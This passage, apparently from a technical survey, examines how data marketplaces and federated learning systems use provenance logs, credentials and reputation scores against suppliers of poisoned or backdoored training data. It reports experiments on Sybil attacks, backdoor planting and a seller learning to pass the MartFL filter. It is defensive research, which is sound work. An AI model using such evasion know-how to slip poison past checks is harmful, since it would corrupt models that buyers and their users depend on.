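where $e_i$ is the new entry, $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means that the two pieces are joined end to end. If someone alters entry 12, then $h_{12}$ changes, and so does every hash after it. Anyone who kept a copy of the latest hash will notice. Large logs arrange the hashes in a tree instead, so that proving an entry's presence takes only about $\log_2 n$ hashes for a log of $n$ entries. For a million entries, that is 20.

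The log establishes the order of entries and that nobody has changed them since, but not that they were correct. If an assessor tests a backdoored model on ordinary questions and passes it, the log will preserve the mistaken "clean" verdict. When someone discovers the backdoor a year later, the operator should add a correction and leave the old verdict in place, so that buyers can see the original assessment and how long the error lasted. A dishonest operator could also keep two versions of the log and show them to different buyers. Each version would look consistent, so the buyers would have to compare their latest hashes to find out.

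### What the buyer verifies

*The AGNTCY Agent Directory Service* (2025), a design for a public directory of AI agents, includes a procedure that a data marketplace could adopt almost unchanged. The buyer retrieves the record and its signature, and checks that the certificate comes from an accepted issuer, names the expected publisher and has a valid date. The buyer then verifies the signature on the hash and requests proof from the log that the entry is there. Each buyer can set further rules, such as accepting only certain issuers or rejecting certificates dated in the future.

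A Sigstore certificate will nearly always have expired by the time a buyer looks at it, so the buyer must check whether it was valid when the publisher signed, using the date in the log. Revocation also depends on the order of events. In the system by Tertulino and colleagues, the ledger checks a hospital's credential every time it submits an update. An update accepted just before the issuer revokes the credential stays in that round, while later ones fail. Because the old credential remains visible on the ledger and anyone could submit it again, the system accepts only credentials issued after the latest revocation.

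Government guidance recommends most of this chain. NSA and its partners advise organizations to sign original datasets, to have each person who changes the data sign the change, and to keep everything in a signed database that only allows additions. They recommend signatures that would withstand a quantum computer. If the database fails its certificate check before a training run, the organization should abort the run and audit the data. They also encourage buyers to require a formal certificate that a dataset contains no known compromised data. Such a certificate doesn't rule out poisoned data, because a saboteur could lie and an honest supplier might have overlooked the poison.

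The closest thing to a successor is guidance on AI supply chains that the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published in October 2025 and revised in March 2026 with agencies from seven other countries, including the NSA. It says that hashes and signatures verify data only against its source and won't reveal changes made before publication. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's summary of the changes, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), the revision added a recommendation to quarantine and test outside data before using it. The agencies therefore treat testing as a separate step that provenance can't replace.

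### A credential check against fake hospitals

Tertulino and colleagues measured how a credential check affects the trained model. They divided 546,028 admissions from MIMIC-IV, a research database of patient records, among ten simulated hospitals with very different patients. In one split, the hospitals' death rates ranged from 0.11 to 10.5 percent. The hospitals jointly trained a small neural network for 50 rounds to predict which patients died in hospital. The researchers scored it by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

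From round 10, an attacker took part with 2, 5, 10 or 15 Sybils, which made up 17 to 60 percent of all participants. In one attack, every Sybil sent the same random numbers. In another, each added its own noise to those numbers so that their updates wouldn't look alike. In a third, the Sybils trained as honest hospitals do, but on real records with the outcomes reversed. With the credential check, the system averaged only updates from credentialed hospitals.

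The researchers compared this check with plain averaging and five defenses that judge updates by their content. Besides the median, these were the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging; Krum, which picks the single update closest to its neighbors; norm clipping, which shrinks oversized updates; and FoolsGold, which gives less weight to participants whose updates resemble one another. The researchers set the expected number of Sybils in the median-style rules and Krum wherever the rule could use it, but a real operator wouldn't know that number.

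The table shows the AUC when Sybils made up half the participants. The figures after ± are standard deviations across runs with different random seeds. Each condition with identical Sybils had five runs, except norm clipping and the check with the median, which had three each. Each condition with reversed outcomes had three runs.

| Defense | Ten identical Sybils | Ten Sybils with reversed outcomes |
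|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.500 | 0.186 ± 0.039 |
| Trimmed mean | below 0.5 | 0.191 ± 0.046 |
| Krum | below 0.5 | 0.113 ± 0.014 |
| Norm clipping | 0.880 ± 0.030 | 0.202 ± 0.031 |
| FoolsGold | 0.888 ± 0.008 | 0.892 ± 0.004 |
| Credential check, then average | 0.873 ± 0.028 | 0.873 ± 0.032 |
| Credential check, then median | 0.893 ± 0.002 | not tested |

Plain averaging had already fallen to 0.568 ± 0.192 with five identical Sybils, while the median still scored 0.892. With ten, the median produced a model that gave every patient the same score.

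Five noisy Sybils defeated FoolsGold, although it looks like the best of the content-based defenses here. The honest hospitals' updates resembled one another more than the Sybils' did, so FoolsGold gradually shifted weight from the hospitals to the Sybils, which had all of it by round 26. The AUC ended at 0.464 ± 0.158. With a little noise, ten Sybils still reduced the median's AUC to 0.500, but FoolsGold held. With a lot of noise, FoolsGold failed, while the median's AUC fell only to 0.792 ± 0.095. An attacker who knows which rule the operator uses can therefore choose the amount of noise that works better against it.

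With the credential check, the AUC was 0.873 ± 0.028 however many identical Sybils attacked, compared with 0.874 ± 0.028 without an attack. Fifteen Sybils using either of the other attacks made almost no difference. The ledger rejected all 15,785 updates that Sybils tried to register during training. Rejected updates never enter the average, so this result follows from the design, and the experiment mainly confirms that the software enforces the rule.

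The protection depends on four assumptions. The issuer must be honest and keep its key safe, the cryptography must work, the ledger must work, and the party combining the updates must use only those that the ledger admitted. The assumption about the issuer matters most, because an attacker can no longer create a participant by generating a key and has to deceive or corrupt the issuer instead. If the issuer certified ten fictitious hospitals, the results in the table's upper rows would apply again. The ledger would show who had been let in and when, which would help an auditor later but wouldn't protect the model in the meantime.

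The check adds little time. Registering an update on a local test ledger took about 50 milliseconds, or 1 percent of the 5 seconds that a hospital spent training in each round. At the prices the researchers assumed, a round for all ten hospitals would cost about $28 on the main Ethereum network and about $0.14 on Arbitrum, a network built on top of it. The researchers acknowledge that ordinary digital certificates would keep Sybils out just as well, at negligible cost, if the hospitals trusted a single operator to check them. The ledger is for consortia whose members want to audit admissions themselves.

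The researchers then removed the Sybils and had one or two of the largest credentialed hospitals train on reversed outcomes. The check followed by averaging scored an AUC of 0.746 ± 0.231 with one insider and 0.411 ± 0.346 with two. Each figure is the average of only three runs, which varied widely. With one insider, two runs ended at 0.886 and 0.874, with no apparent effect from the attack, and the third ended at 0.480. With two, the results were 0.810, 0.219 and 0.204. When the researchers used the median instead of the average, the AUC stayed at 0.894 ± 0.002 with one insider and 0.893 ± 0.001 with two, since the insiders were still a minority.

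This is good evidence for combining a credential check with robust aggregation, at least against clumsy sabotage. The insiders made the model worse at its main task, which an ordinary test would reveal. Tertulino and colleagues didn't test insiders who plant a backdoor, coordinate their updates or lie about how much data they have. The data for all ten hospitals came from one hospital system's records, so real institutions might differ in ways that make honest updates harder to combine.

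The experiment tested credentials rather than earned records. A hospital's access depended on its licence, so one that had sent 40 good updates had no more standing than one sending its first. Tertulino and colleagues were wary of reputation because participants can be judged only after they have acted, honest newcomers start at a disadvantage, and a patient attacker can build up a good reputation before striking. These problems also apply to a marketplace. Their ledger provides part of a track record by showing which hospital submitted which update in each round. It doesn't show whether the updates were good, so an operator would still have to add those verdicts and decide how many good updates are enough.

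## Turning a history into an admission decision

The operator must still decide who may sell, given a log of deliveries and verdicts. The usual method is to compute a reputation score from the log and admit every supplier whose score reaches a threshold. The formula and the threshold together determine how much misconduct the marketplace tolerates, sometimes in ways the operator didn't intend.

### The beta score

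Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a formula that later systems have often copied. It needs only the number of good deliveries $g$ and the number of bad ones $b$:

$$R = \frac{g+1}{g+b+2}.$$

The result estimates the chance that the next delivery will be good. It is the average of a beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each rate of good deliveries is, given the record so far. Before the first delivery, every rate is equally plausible, so a newcomer scores 0.5. One good delivery raises the score to 0.67, whereas the simple proportion of good deliveries would be 1.

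Suppose an operator admits suppliers who score at least 0.95.

| Record | Score | Admitted |
|---|---|---|
| No deliveries | 0.500 | No |
| 18 clean | 0.950 | Yes |
| 50 clean | 0.981 | Yes |
| 50 clean, 1 bad | 0.962 | Yes |
| 50 clean, 2 bad | 0.944 | No |
| 56 clean, 2 bad | 0.950 | Yes |

If the supplier in the running example poisons its 51st delivery and the operator catches it, the supplier stays above the threshold and can sell again the next day. A second detected attack would exclude it, but only until it had made six more clean deliveries, assuming it could make them somewhere. At this threshold, 19 good deliveries offset each bad one, so a supplier could deliver one bad batch in every 20 forever. That may be acceptable for sloppy labeling, but it makes little sense for backdoors, since part of one delivery can be enough to plant one.

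An operator can penalize bad deliveries more heavily. Counting each one double would lower our supplier's score to 0.944 after its first bad delivery. But a supplier with 500 clean deliveries would stay above 0.95 even if the operator counted its first bad delivery 25 times. A simpler rule is to suspend any supplier for confirmed poisoning, whatever its score, and use the score only for ordinary faults, but this also suspends an honest supplier who unknowingly passed on someone else's poisoned data.

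Jøsang and Ismail also suggested giving old feedback less weight, because suppliers change. After each delivery, the operator multiplies both counts by a forgetting factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 and then adds the new result:

$$g_i = \lambda g_{i-1} + x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is 1 for a good delivery and 0 for a bad one. The bad count works the same way. With $\lambda = 0.95$, 50 clean deliveries score 0.951, one bad delivery cuts that to 0.903, and the supplier needs 47 more clean ones to return to 0.95. This is much stricter than the plain formula, mainly because forgetting also limits how good a record can get. The good count can never exceed $1/(1-\lambda)$, which is 20 here. With $\lambda = 0.9$ the limit is 10, the highest possible score is about 0.917, and a threshold of 0.95 would exclude everyone. The operator therefore has to choose the two numbers together. Forgetting also erases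 old offenses, which suits a supplier who alternates good and bad conduct.

The score can also give more weight to larger transactions. Suppose a supplier built its record with 50 deliveries of 100 documents each. If a full delivery is 10,000 documents, these add up to half a delivery, and the score is 0.6 instead of 0.981.

### Weighting ratings by who gives them

The formula works the same way whether the verdicts come from an operator's own tests or from buyers' ratings. Some buyers' ratings deserve more weight than others, so Jøsang and Ismail discount each rating according to the rater's own record. Fifty good ratings from a buyer with eight good marks and no bad ones count as about 6.7, while ratings from a buyer with no record count as zero, however many there are.

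EigenTrust, a method that Stanford researchers published in 2003 for file-sharing networks, applies this idea to a whole network at once. Each participant $i$ subtracts its unsatisfactory exchanges with participant $j$ from its satisfactory ones and replaces any negative result with zero. It then divides by its total over all partners to get $c_{ij}$, the share of its trust that goes to $j$. A participant's standing is the sum of the trust it receives, weighted by the standing of those who give it:

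$$t_j = \sum_i c_{ij}\, t_i.$$

Each participant's standing depends on everyone else's, so the software starts with equal values and repeats the calculation until the values settle. Dividing each participant's ratings by their total prevents anyone from gaining influence by handing out enormous ratings.

EigenTrust suits a consortium whose members use one another's data better than it suits an ordinary marketplace, where buyers rate suppliers but nobody rates the buyers. Its scores add up to 1 across the network, so they can rank suppliers but don't estimate anyone's chance of delivering good data. Because each participant's ratings are divided by their total, a participant who has dealt with only one partner gives that partner all of its trust, whether they had one satisfactory exchange or 50. The method also assumes that participants who supply good data judge others honestly, which a ring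 of fake raters can exploit.

### What 50 clean deliveries prove

A score of 0.981 looks reassuring, but the evidence behind it is fairly weak. If a supplier delivers bad data at a constant rate $p$, the chance of 50 clean deliveries in a row is $(1-p)^{50}$. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest rate that the record leaves reasonably plausible:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/50} \approx 0.058.$$

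The record therefore rules out, with 95 percent confidence, a poisoning rate above about 5.8 percent of a supplier's deliveries. If all 100 suppliers in the running example poisoned at that rate, the chance of at least one bad delivery in the next round would be 99.75 percent. To show that a supplier poisons no more than one delivery in 10,000, an operator would need about 30,000 clean deliveries, which would take more than 570 years at one a week. The 5.8 percent limit also assumes that the verdicts on past deliveries are right. If the operator's checks catch only half of bad deliveries, the limit roughly doubles.

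Even this limited conclusion assumes that a supplier's conduct in one delivery is independent of its conduct in the others. As ElSalamouny et al. (2009) explain, the beta model represents each participant by a fixed probability of success. This reasonably describes a careless supplier, whose mistakes are more or less random. But a supplier who has decided to behave for 50 deliveries and attack on the 51st has no chance of poisoning the first 50 and a 100 percent chance of poisoning the next. More clean deliveries would lower the calculated bound without making the attack any less likely, because the supplier chose when to attack.

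### Where to set the threshold

The right threshold depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose that a good delivery is worth $G$ to a buyer and a bad one costs it $L$. If the chance of a good delivery is $p$, the buyer gains on average when

$$p \ge \frac{L}{L+G}.$$

A threshold of 0.95 therefore suits a buyer that loses 19 times as much from a bad delivery as it gains from a good one. If a backdoor in the bank's assistant would cost 1,000 times what a clean delivery is worth, the threshold rises to about 0.999. A supplier would need 999 clean deliveries to reach it, and few would ever make that many.

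Buyers with different stakes can use the same record and set their own thresholds. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), whoever hands a task to an AI agent sets this threshold privately. The amount of data or money also matters. *AgentValve* (2026), a proposal for payments to AI agents, warns that a buyer who turns a global score directly into a payment decision can put any amount at risk, because the score doesn't limit the size of the payment. An admission rule therefore has to cover how much a supplier may deliver as well as whether it may deliver at all.

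### What existing marketplaces score

So far, $g$ and $b$ have counted good and bad data. Marketplaces often count something easier. Datafund's *Agent Data Exchange*, where AI agents buy and sell data, publishes its formula. A seller encrypts a file and creates an escrow, which holds the buyer's payment until the seller reveals the decryption key. From the record of these escrows, the exchange computes a score between 0 and 1,000:

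| Component | Weight |
|---|---|
| Share of escrows completed | 40% |
| Few disputes | 30% |
| Total value exchanged | 15% |
| Time since first escrow | 10% |
| Delivery speed | 5% |

None of these components measures the content of the data. Disputes come closest, but buyers can only dispute faults they notice, and they won't notice a good backdoor. If the components simply add up, a seller who completes every escrow promptly and without disputes earns 750 points before counting volume or age. That falls in the Gold tier, for which Datafund's advice to buyers is "Proceed — reliable." A supplier of poisoned data could earn those points as easily as an honest supplier. The score may still be useful for identifying sellers who take the money and don't deliver, which appears to be its purpose.

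Wu and Konstantinidis found that existing reputation systems mostly assess how a party behaves and overlook the quality of the data it shares.

Datafund identifies the agents on its exchange using ERC-8004, a proposed standard for public registries of AI agents on blockchains. The standard also has a registry for ratings, which has been live on Ethereum since January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li et al., 2026) covers all the ratings on three blockchains through mid-May, more than 150,000. Raters can enter almost any number and label it however they like, so the registry contains uptime percentages, yes-or-no reachability tests and revenue in dollars alongside ordinary ratings. Even ratings with the same label can use different scales. Those labeled "review" had a median of 4, but a quarter of them were 86 or higher, apparently because some people rated out of 5 and others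 out of 100.

The registry's built-in summary is a plain average, so one extreme rating can control it, just as one extreme update can control an average of model updates. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero. Capping ratings at 100 prevents this but doesn't help much with short records. At a threshold of 90, the median agent needed only one more perfect rating to qualify.

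At least about 99 percent of the ratings came with neither proof of payment nor a link to a task, so an outsider can't tell whether the rater ever dealt with the agent. The standard's designers do warn against unfiltered averages and expect separate services to compute proper scores. They also planned a registry for independent checks of agents' work, but Xiong and colleagues found no live version of it.

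### A simulated market with and without reputation

*Designing Reputation Systems for Manufacturing Data Trading Markets* (Yamamoto and Hayashi, 2025) simulates how a whole market changes when buyers see reputation scores. In the model, 2,000 suppliers and 2,000 buyers traded for 120 months. Suppliers could compete on price, trust or quality, or follow a standard strategy, and they learned which paid best. The study compared five scoring systems with a market that had no reputation system. The five included a version of the beta score, a system that gives recent reviews more weight, and one based on PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, which resembles EigenTrust.

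The market without reputation had the highest average data quality. Every scoring system lowered quality slightly but raised the combined revenue of the suppliers and the marketplace. PageRank produced the most revenue and the lowest quality, because a few highly ranked suppliers attracted most of the trade and their data wasn't consistently good. PeerTrust, which combines the reviewer's credibility, the quality of the data and the age of the review, spread trade more widely among suppliers. A hybrid of PeerTrust and the beta score matched prices to quality more closely than any other scoring system.

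Yamamoto and Hayashi's simulation doesn't establish that reputation makes data worse, because its buyers choose partly on the data's true quality, even though the paper describes a market where buyers can't verify quality before paying. Reputation therefore mostly distracts the simulated buyers from quality they can already see. In a real market it would have to substitute for information that buyers lack, and it could improve quality instead. The simulation also had no hostile suppliers, and the researchers didn't test how much the results depended on their chosen settings. The PageRank finding seems the most useful for an operator, since a score that rewards popularity can concentrate a market on a few suppliers, leaving buyers heavily dependent on each one.

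### Whether good records predict good work

Amazon Mechanical Turk, which paid people for small online tasks from 2005 to 2026, offers real-world evidence about admission rules based on track records. Researchers used it for surveys, and in 2018 Amazon tried to reposition it as a tool for annotating AI training data, according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"*. Customers approved or rejected each piece of work and could restrict a task to workers with an approval rate of, say, 95 percent.

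Screening workers by approval rate worked well at first. In an experiment published in 2014 with 694 American workers, 33.9 percent of those with approval rates below 95 percent failed at least one attention check, compared with 2.6 percent of those above. On one check, 16.4 percent of the low-rated workers said they had suffered a fatal heart attack while watching television. In a second experiment, the researchers found only 30 low-rated workers in ten days. They thought this was more likely because the system was driving bad workers out than because customers were approving work too readily.

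Later evidence suggests that customers approved too much work. *Evaluating CloudResearch's Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality* (Hauser, Moss and colleagues, 2022) reports that customers had rejected just 0.5 percent of 40 million submissions made through CloudResearch, a service that helps researchers run studies on Mechanical Turk. Studies of data quality typically find that 8 to 12 percent of responses are poor. Rejecting work took effort and risked punishing someone who had tried, and many ethics boards forbade researchers from withholding payment. Amazon's rules also inflated approval rates, because the system approved any work that a customer hadn't reviewed within 30 days (Amazon Mechanical Turk, *Closure FAQs*, 2026).

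By 2024, a high approval rate did little to identify attentive workers on Mechanical Turk. Kay (2025), in *Why you shouldn't trust data collected on MTurk*, gave workers 27 pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk." Attentive people who agree with one should disagree with the other, and on two rival platforms most pairs were negatively correlated, as expected. On Mechanical Turk, 26 of the 27 pairs were positively correlated, both in an open sample and among workers with more than 500 completed tasks and an approval rate above 95 percent. Standard checks for carelessness excluded 61 percent of the workers who met those thresholds, compared with 47 percent of the open sample.

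Automation may be part of the reason. Kay also asked the workers whether they were a large language model, and 22.5 percent of the well-rated group answered yes. Some of them may have been programs, but careless people could have given the same answer. Another 34 percent replied "English," as if the question had been about the language they spoke. Whether they were people or programs, these respondents had collected hundreds of approvals. Amazon closed Mechanical Turk on September 30, 2026.

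Records based on actual tests were much more reliable. CloudResearch tested workers with its own quality checks, combined the results with researchers' complaints and technical signs of fraud, and sorted about 165,000 workers into approved and blocked groups. In the comparison by Hauser and colleagues, several of whom work for the company, 3 percent of approved workers gave an implausible answer when asked what they would pay for a soda, compared with 18.8 percent of workers who met the usual approval requirement and 35.8 percent of blocked workers. *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data* (Shimoni and Axelrod, 2025) found a similar contrast. Workers with 95 percent approval and workers recruited without any requirement both missed many attention checks, while "Masters," whose performance Amazon monitored statistically, almost never missed one.

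A track record can therefore predict carelessness as long as someone examines the work before marking it good, so an operator should leave unexamined deliveries out of the score. If the operator had tested only 10 of our supplier's 50 deliveries, the score would be 11/12, or 0.917, and the supplier would miss the threshold. None of this evidence is about sabotage, however. The bad workers wanted to be paid for little effort and did nearly every task badly, so testing some of their work showed what the rest was like.

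### Suppliers with no record

A threshold of 0.95 excludes every newcomer, since a new supplier scores 0.5 and needs 18 clean deliveries to qualify. Applied strictly, the rule would limit the marketplace to its founding members. If the operator relaxes it for newcomers, a banned supplier can return under a new name and use the same exemption. The terms for newcomers have to be strict enough that a banned supplier loses more than it gains by starting again, which also burdens honest newcomers.

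Jøsang and Ismail noticed the problem in 2002 and mentioned that Consumer Reports had partly solved it. Its staff rated online merchants by making test purchases, so a new shop didn't have to wait for customer reviews. A data marketplace could likewise buy or request trial deliveries and test them without letting anyone train on them. This lets a careful newcomer qualify, but an attacker can easily pass by sending clean trial data.

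*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) suggests demonstration tasks of this kind for AI agents that sell their services, as well as restricting newcomers to isolated, low-risk work or requiring a larger deposit that they lose if they perform badly. It leaves open which combination is best. A credential can also help, because an operator may reasonably trust a licensed hospital with no deliveries more than an anonymous account with none.

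### Records from other tasks and earlier versions

A supplier may also be new to a task but have a long record elsewhere. Someone with 50 clean deliveries of image captions might start selling transcripts for training AI agents, which can cause harm in quite different ways. AgentReputation would keep a separate "reputation card" for each type of work. Each entry would record the verification method and its strength, with expert adversarial review ranking above automated tests.

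Chishti and colleagues illustrate this with two agents competing to audit software that controls $10 million. The first has completed ten security tasks and 500 debugging tasks, with a 92 percent success rate in debugging that automated tests confirmed. The second has completed 50 debugging tasks with an 88 percent success rate and 30 security audits with an 85 percent success rate, and human experts checked the audits. Pooling each agent's work into one beta score would give the first about 0.92 and the second about 0.86, so the first would get the job. With separate cards, the second would be the better choice, because the first agent's debugging record wouldn't count and its security tasks would count for little, since only automated scanners had checked them. The framework would then use the cards to decide which data and tools an agent may access, how large a deposit it needs and how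 closely to check its next job.

The proposal is sensible but untested, and nobody has yet worked out how to measure the strength of a verification method. Separate cards also make each record shorter. If our supplier's 50 clean deliveries were split equally among five types of data, each card would show ten and score 0.917, below the threshold. The upper bound on the supplier's bad-delivery rate for each type would rise from 5.8 to about 26 percent. An operator also has to decide which tasks are similar enough to share a card, which is difficult because a backdoor in one kind of data may look nothing like a backdoor in another.

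AI agents raise a further problem, which Chishti and colleagues don't address. The company behind an agent can replace the underlying model while the agent keeps its name and score. In ERC-8004, ratings belong to an identity number, and the owner can change the file that describes the agent or transfer the identity to someone else. A marketplace could record the model version with each delivery and start a new card whenever it changes, but suppliers who update often would then never build up a record. The marketplace could compromise by carrying over part of the old record. Keeping half of 50 clean deliveries would give the new version a score of 0.963, which is above the threshold, but keeping a quarter would give it only 0.931, which is below. The right fraction depends on how similarly the two versions behave, which the operator can find out only by testing the new one.

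## Checking deliveries, and the poison that checks miss

A record of 50 clean deliveries shows only that somebody checked 50 deliveries and found nothing wrong, so its value depends on what the checks can detect.

### What a spot check can find

Having an expert read all 10,000 documents in a delivery is expensive, so an operator might check a random sample. Suppose that 250 of the documents in our supplier's 51st delivery are poisoned and an inspector reads 100. If the inspector recognizes a poisoned document with probability $r$, the chance of finding at least one is about

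$$1-(1-0.025\,r)^{100}.$$

An inspector who recognizes every poisoned document will find at least one about 92 percent of the time. If the inspector recognizes only one in twenty, the chance falls to about 12 percent. To have a 95 percent chance, the first inspector has to read 118 documents and the second about 2,400. Sampling therefore takes little effort and works well for obvious poison, such as strings of gibberish, but not for poison that looks like ordinary text.

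Even the poor inspector would probably catch a supplier who poisoned every delivery, since 50 such deliveries would all pass only about 0.2 percent of the time. But this assumes that misses are random and independent from one delivery to the next. If the inspector can't recognize this kind of poison, all 50 will pass.

An inspector who wrongly flags one clean document in 100 will flag at least one document in 63 percent of clean 100-document samples, so the operator can't reject a delivery because of a single flag.

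Software can check every document, but it may recognize even less of the poison. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) studies poison hidden in training data that people offer as a way to raise benchmark scores. One test used a perplexity filter, which removes text that is hard for a language model to predict. With false alarms capped at 5 percent of good examples, the filter caught 2.8 percent of the poisoned examples for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. At those rates, it would remove 7 of the 250 poisoned documents in our delivery and nearly 490 of the 9,750 good ones. The filter missed most of the poison because the poisoned examples were easier to predict than ordinary ones.

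Other automatic checks have done no better. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors and a language model judge on poisoned contributions, and most configurations detected none of the poison. Buyers who let AI agents choose their data are also at risk. In *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026), no combination of agent and prompt noticed a poisoned public dataset more than 14 percent of the time.

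### Reputation scores built on a filter

In federated learning, the operator has to filter updates instead of documents. Bouchiha and Blanc (2026), in *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning*, studied the effect of turning such a filter's results into a reputation score. They had 20 workers, six of them malicious, train image classifiers on three datasets, which covered clothing, traffic signs and everyday objects. Two of their three attacks planted backdoors, and the third made the model worse overall.

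Their own filter, R2-NNM, blends each update with its nearest neighbors, giving more weight to workers with good reputations, and then keeps the blended updates that lie closest together. Each round, a worker gets a high mark if its update passes and a low mark if it fails. The mark also depends on how far the update lies from the others. The reputation score is a running average of these marks, so it measures how often a worker agrees with the majority.

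They compared seven filters by detection rate and false-alarm rate, and used those rates to simulate the reputation scores. In each simulated round, a malicious worker's chance of passing was one minus the detection rate, and an honest worker's was one minus the false-alarm rate. The table shows the results for one of the backdoors on traffic signs, when every worker had similar data.

| Filter | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Average honest score | Average malicious score |
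|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSight | 0% | 0% | 0.973 | 0.760 |
| AutoDFL | 49.2% | 28.7% | 0.773 | 0.414 |
| SSMTD | 97.6% | 46.8% | 0.647 | 0.082 |
| FLAME | 96.8% | 38.7% | 0.708 | 0.085 |
| Multi-Krum | 96.0% | 25.6% | 0.794 | 0.084 |
| NNM (no reputation weights) | 96.0% | 23.5% | 0.795 | 0.083 |
| R2-NNM | 96.0% | 22.9% | 0.794 | 0.082 |

DeepSight passed every update, and the malicious workers ended with an average score of 0.760. Only the adjustment for distance put their scores below those of the honest workers. Under AutoDFL, honest workers averaged 0.773. A score of about 0.77 could therefore belong to a typical malicious worker in one marketplace and a typical honest worker in another, so a record that moves between marketplaces needs to include the name of the check that produced it.

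Under every filter that detected anything, the honest workers averaged less than 0.8. A threshold of 0.95 would exclude nearly all of them.

Reputation also did little to improve the filter. R2-NNM had the same detection rate as NNM, which doesn't use reputation, and a false-alarm rate only 0.6 percentage points lower. The simulated scores mostly show that a better filter produces more informative scores, which follows from how the simulation works.

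AutoDFL's results are a warning for systems such as Gauntlet, which also judge an update by how much it improves the model. Against the other backdoor on the same traffic-sign data, AutoDFL flagged 18.3 percent of malicious updates and 30.8 percent of honest ones, so a worker was more likely to lose credit for an honest update than for a backdoored one.

The same rates show why even a good filter may not expose an occasional attacker. If a supplier poisons a share $q$ of its deliveries, the detection rate is $d$ and the false-alarm rate is $f$, then in the long run the share of its deliveries marked good is

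$$1-f-q\,(d-f).$$

An honest supplier's share is $1-f$. At R2-NNM's rates, a supplier who poisons one delivery in 51 would score only about 0.014 lower than an honest one. Over 51 deliveries, random false alarms alone would typically move an honest supplier's score by about 0.06, four times that gap.

Using the clothing data, Bouchiha and Blanc also delayed the start of the attack from round 0 to round 60. Detection rates barely changed, from 99 to 98 percent, and the backdoor still worked on only about 10 percent of test images. But false alarms rose from 7 to 26 percent with Multi-Krum and from 0 to 13 percent with R2-NNM. Bouchiha and Blanc suggest that a late attacker has had time to blend in with honest workers.

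Multi-Krum's false alarms have a simpler explanation. It always accepts 13 of the 20 updates, so before the attack starts it rejects seven honest updates in every round. Once six workers turn malicious and it rejects all six of their updates, it rejects only one of the 14 honest ones. A filter with a fixed quota therefore damages honest workers' records most when nobody is attacking. If the attack runs from round 60 to round 100, Multi-Krum raises 60 × 7 + 40 × 1 = 460 false alarms among 1,760 honest updates, or 26 percent. The same calculation gives 7 percent for an attack from the start and 18 percent for one starting in round 30, and both match the measured rates. Rejections before the attack probably also explain the rise with R2-NNM.

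These results are for a small group of 20 workers. With 100 workers, R2-NNM's detection rate fell from 96 to 86 percent. The simulation also treated all honest workers alike, whereas in a real consortium the false alarms would probably fall mainly on honest workers with unusual data.

### Honest suppliers whom the checks reject

In a marketplace that pays for accepted updates, an honest supplier loses money as well as reputation from a false alarm. Song and colleagues measured this with ten sellers, three of whom planted backdoors. Six of the 11 rules they tested for combining updates limit or reweight parts of the updates without accepting or rejecting any seller. Under those rules, every seller gets paid and the operator has no verdict to record.

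The table shows how the other five performed on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 categories. Backdoor success is the share of images with the trigger that the model misclassified as the attacker wanted.

| Rule | Honest sellers accepted | Malicious sellers accepted | Accuracy | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 100% | 100% | 46.3% | 79.8% |
| FLTrust | 98.6% | 96.1% | 48.4% | 79.8% |
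| DeepSight | 95.3% | 92.8% | 46.9% | 78.9% |
| MartFL | 62.5% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 74.9% |
| Bulyan | 72.4% | 97.8% | 10.7% | 33.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 17.7% | 58.6% | 19.1% | 90.7% |

Multi-Krum and Bulyan accepted malicious sellers more often than honest ones, so a track record based on their decisions would rank the attackers higher. MartFL did the same on a set of hospital discharge records, accepting 57.2 percent of malicious sellers and 52.5 percent of honest ones. It groups similar updates and treats the main cluster as trustworthy. In the hospital data, the attackers' updates formed a dense cluster, while the honest sellers' updates had little in common.

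Multi-Krum caught at least 96 percent of the attackers in Bouchiha and Blanc's tests. On two of Song and colleagues' other datasets, it accepted no malicious sellers, but it accepted only three of the seven honest sellers. A filter's detection rate therefore depends heavily on the data and the attack, and an operator should measure it on the marketplace's own goods before relying on the filter.

On CIFAR-100 with ten sellers, no setting the researchers tried accepted at most 20 percent of malicious sellers while keeping accuracy at 40 percent or higher. MartFL met both limits with 100 sellers, accepting 12 percent of the malicious ones with an accuracy of 44.5 percent. But that meant accepting 3.6 of the 30 attackers per round, compared with about 1.3 when there were only three attackers. The backdoor still worked a third of the time.

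An attacker can also learn to pass the filter. In one experiment, a malicious seller who knew nothing about MartFL's inner workings submitted variations and observed which ones earned payment. It learned to send updates with less random variation than honest ones. After 11 to 20 rounds, its acceptance rate settled at about 60 percent. Song and colleagues calculate that it breaks even after about 31 rounds. If $c$ is the number of rounds spent learning, $s$ the later acceptance rate and $p$ the payment, they put its net revenue after $T$ rounds at

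$$(T-2c)\,s\,p,$$

which reaches zero at $T=2c$, with $c\approx 15.5$. This counts the income lost while learning as a cost on top of not receiving it. An attacker who spends nothing on its updates is ahead from the first payment. The estimate also rests on only two runs. FLTrust accepted the same attacker from the first round.

Protecting patients' privacy makes honest sellers look suspicious too. Under differential privacy, a clinic adds random noise to its update to limit what anyone can infer about a single patient. When honest sellers added the most noise tested, FLTrust's acceptance of them fell from 99.7 to 51.0 percent, and MartFL's from 64.2 to 37.1 percent. MartFL's acceptance of malicious sellers, who added no noise, rose from about 42 to 67 percent, because their updates were harder to distinguish from the scattered honest ones.

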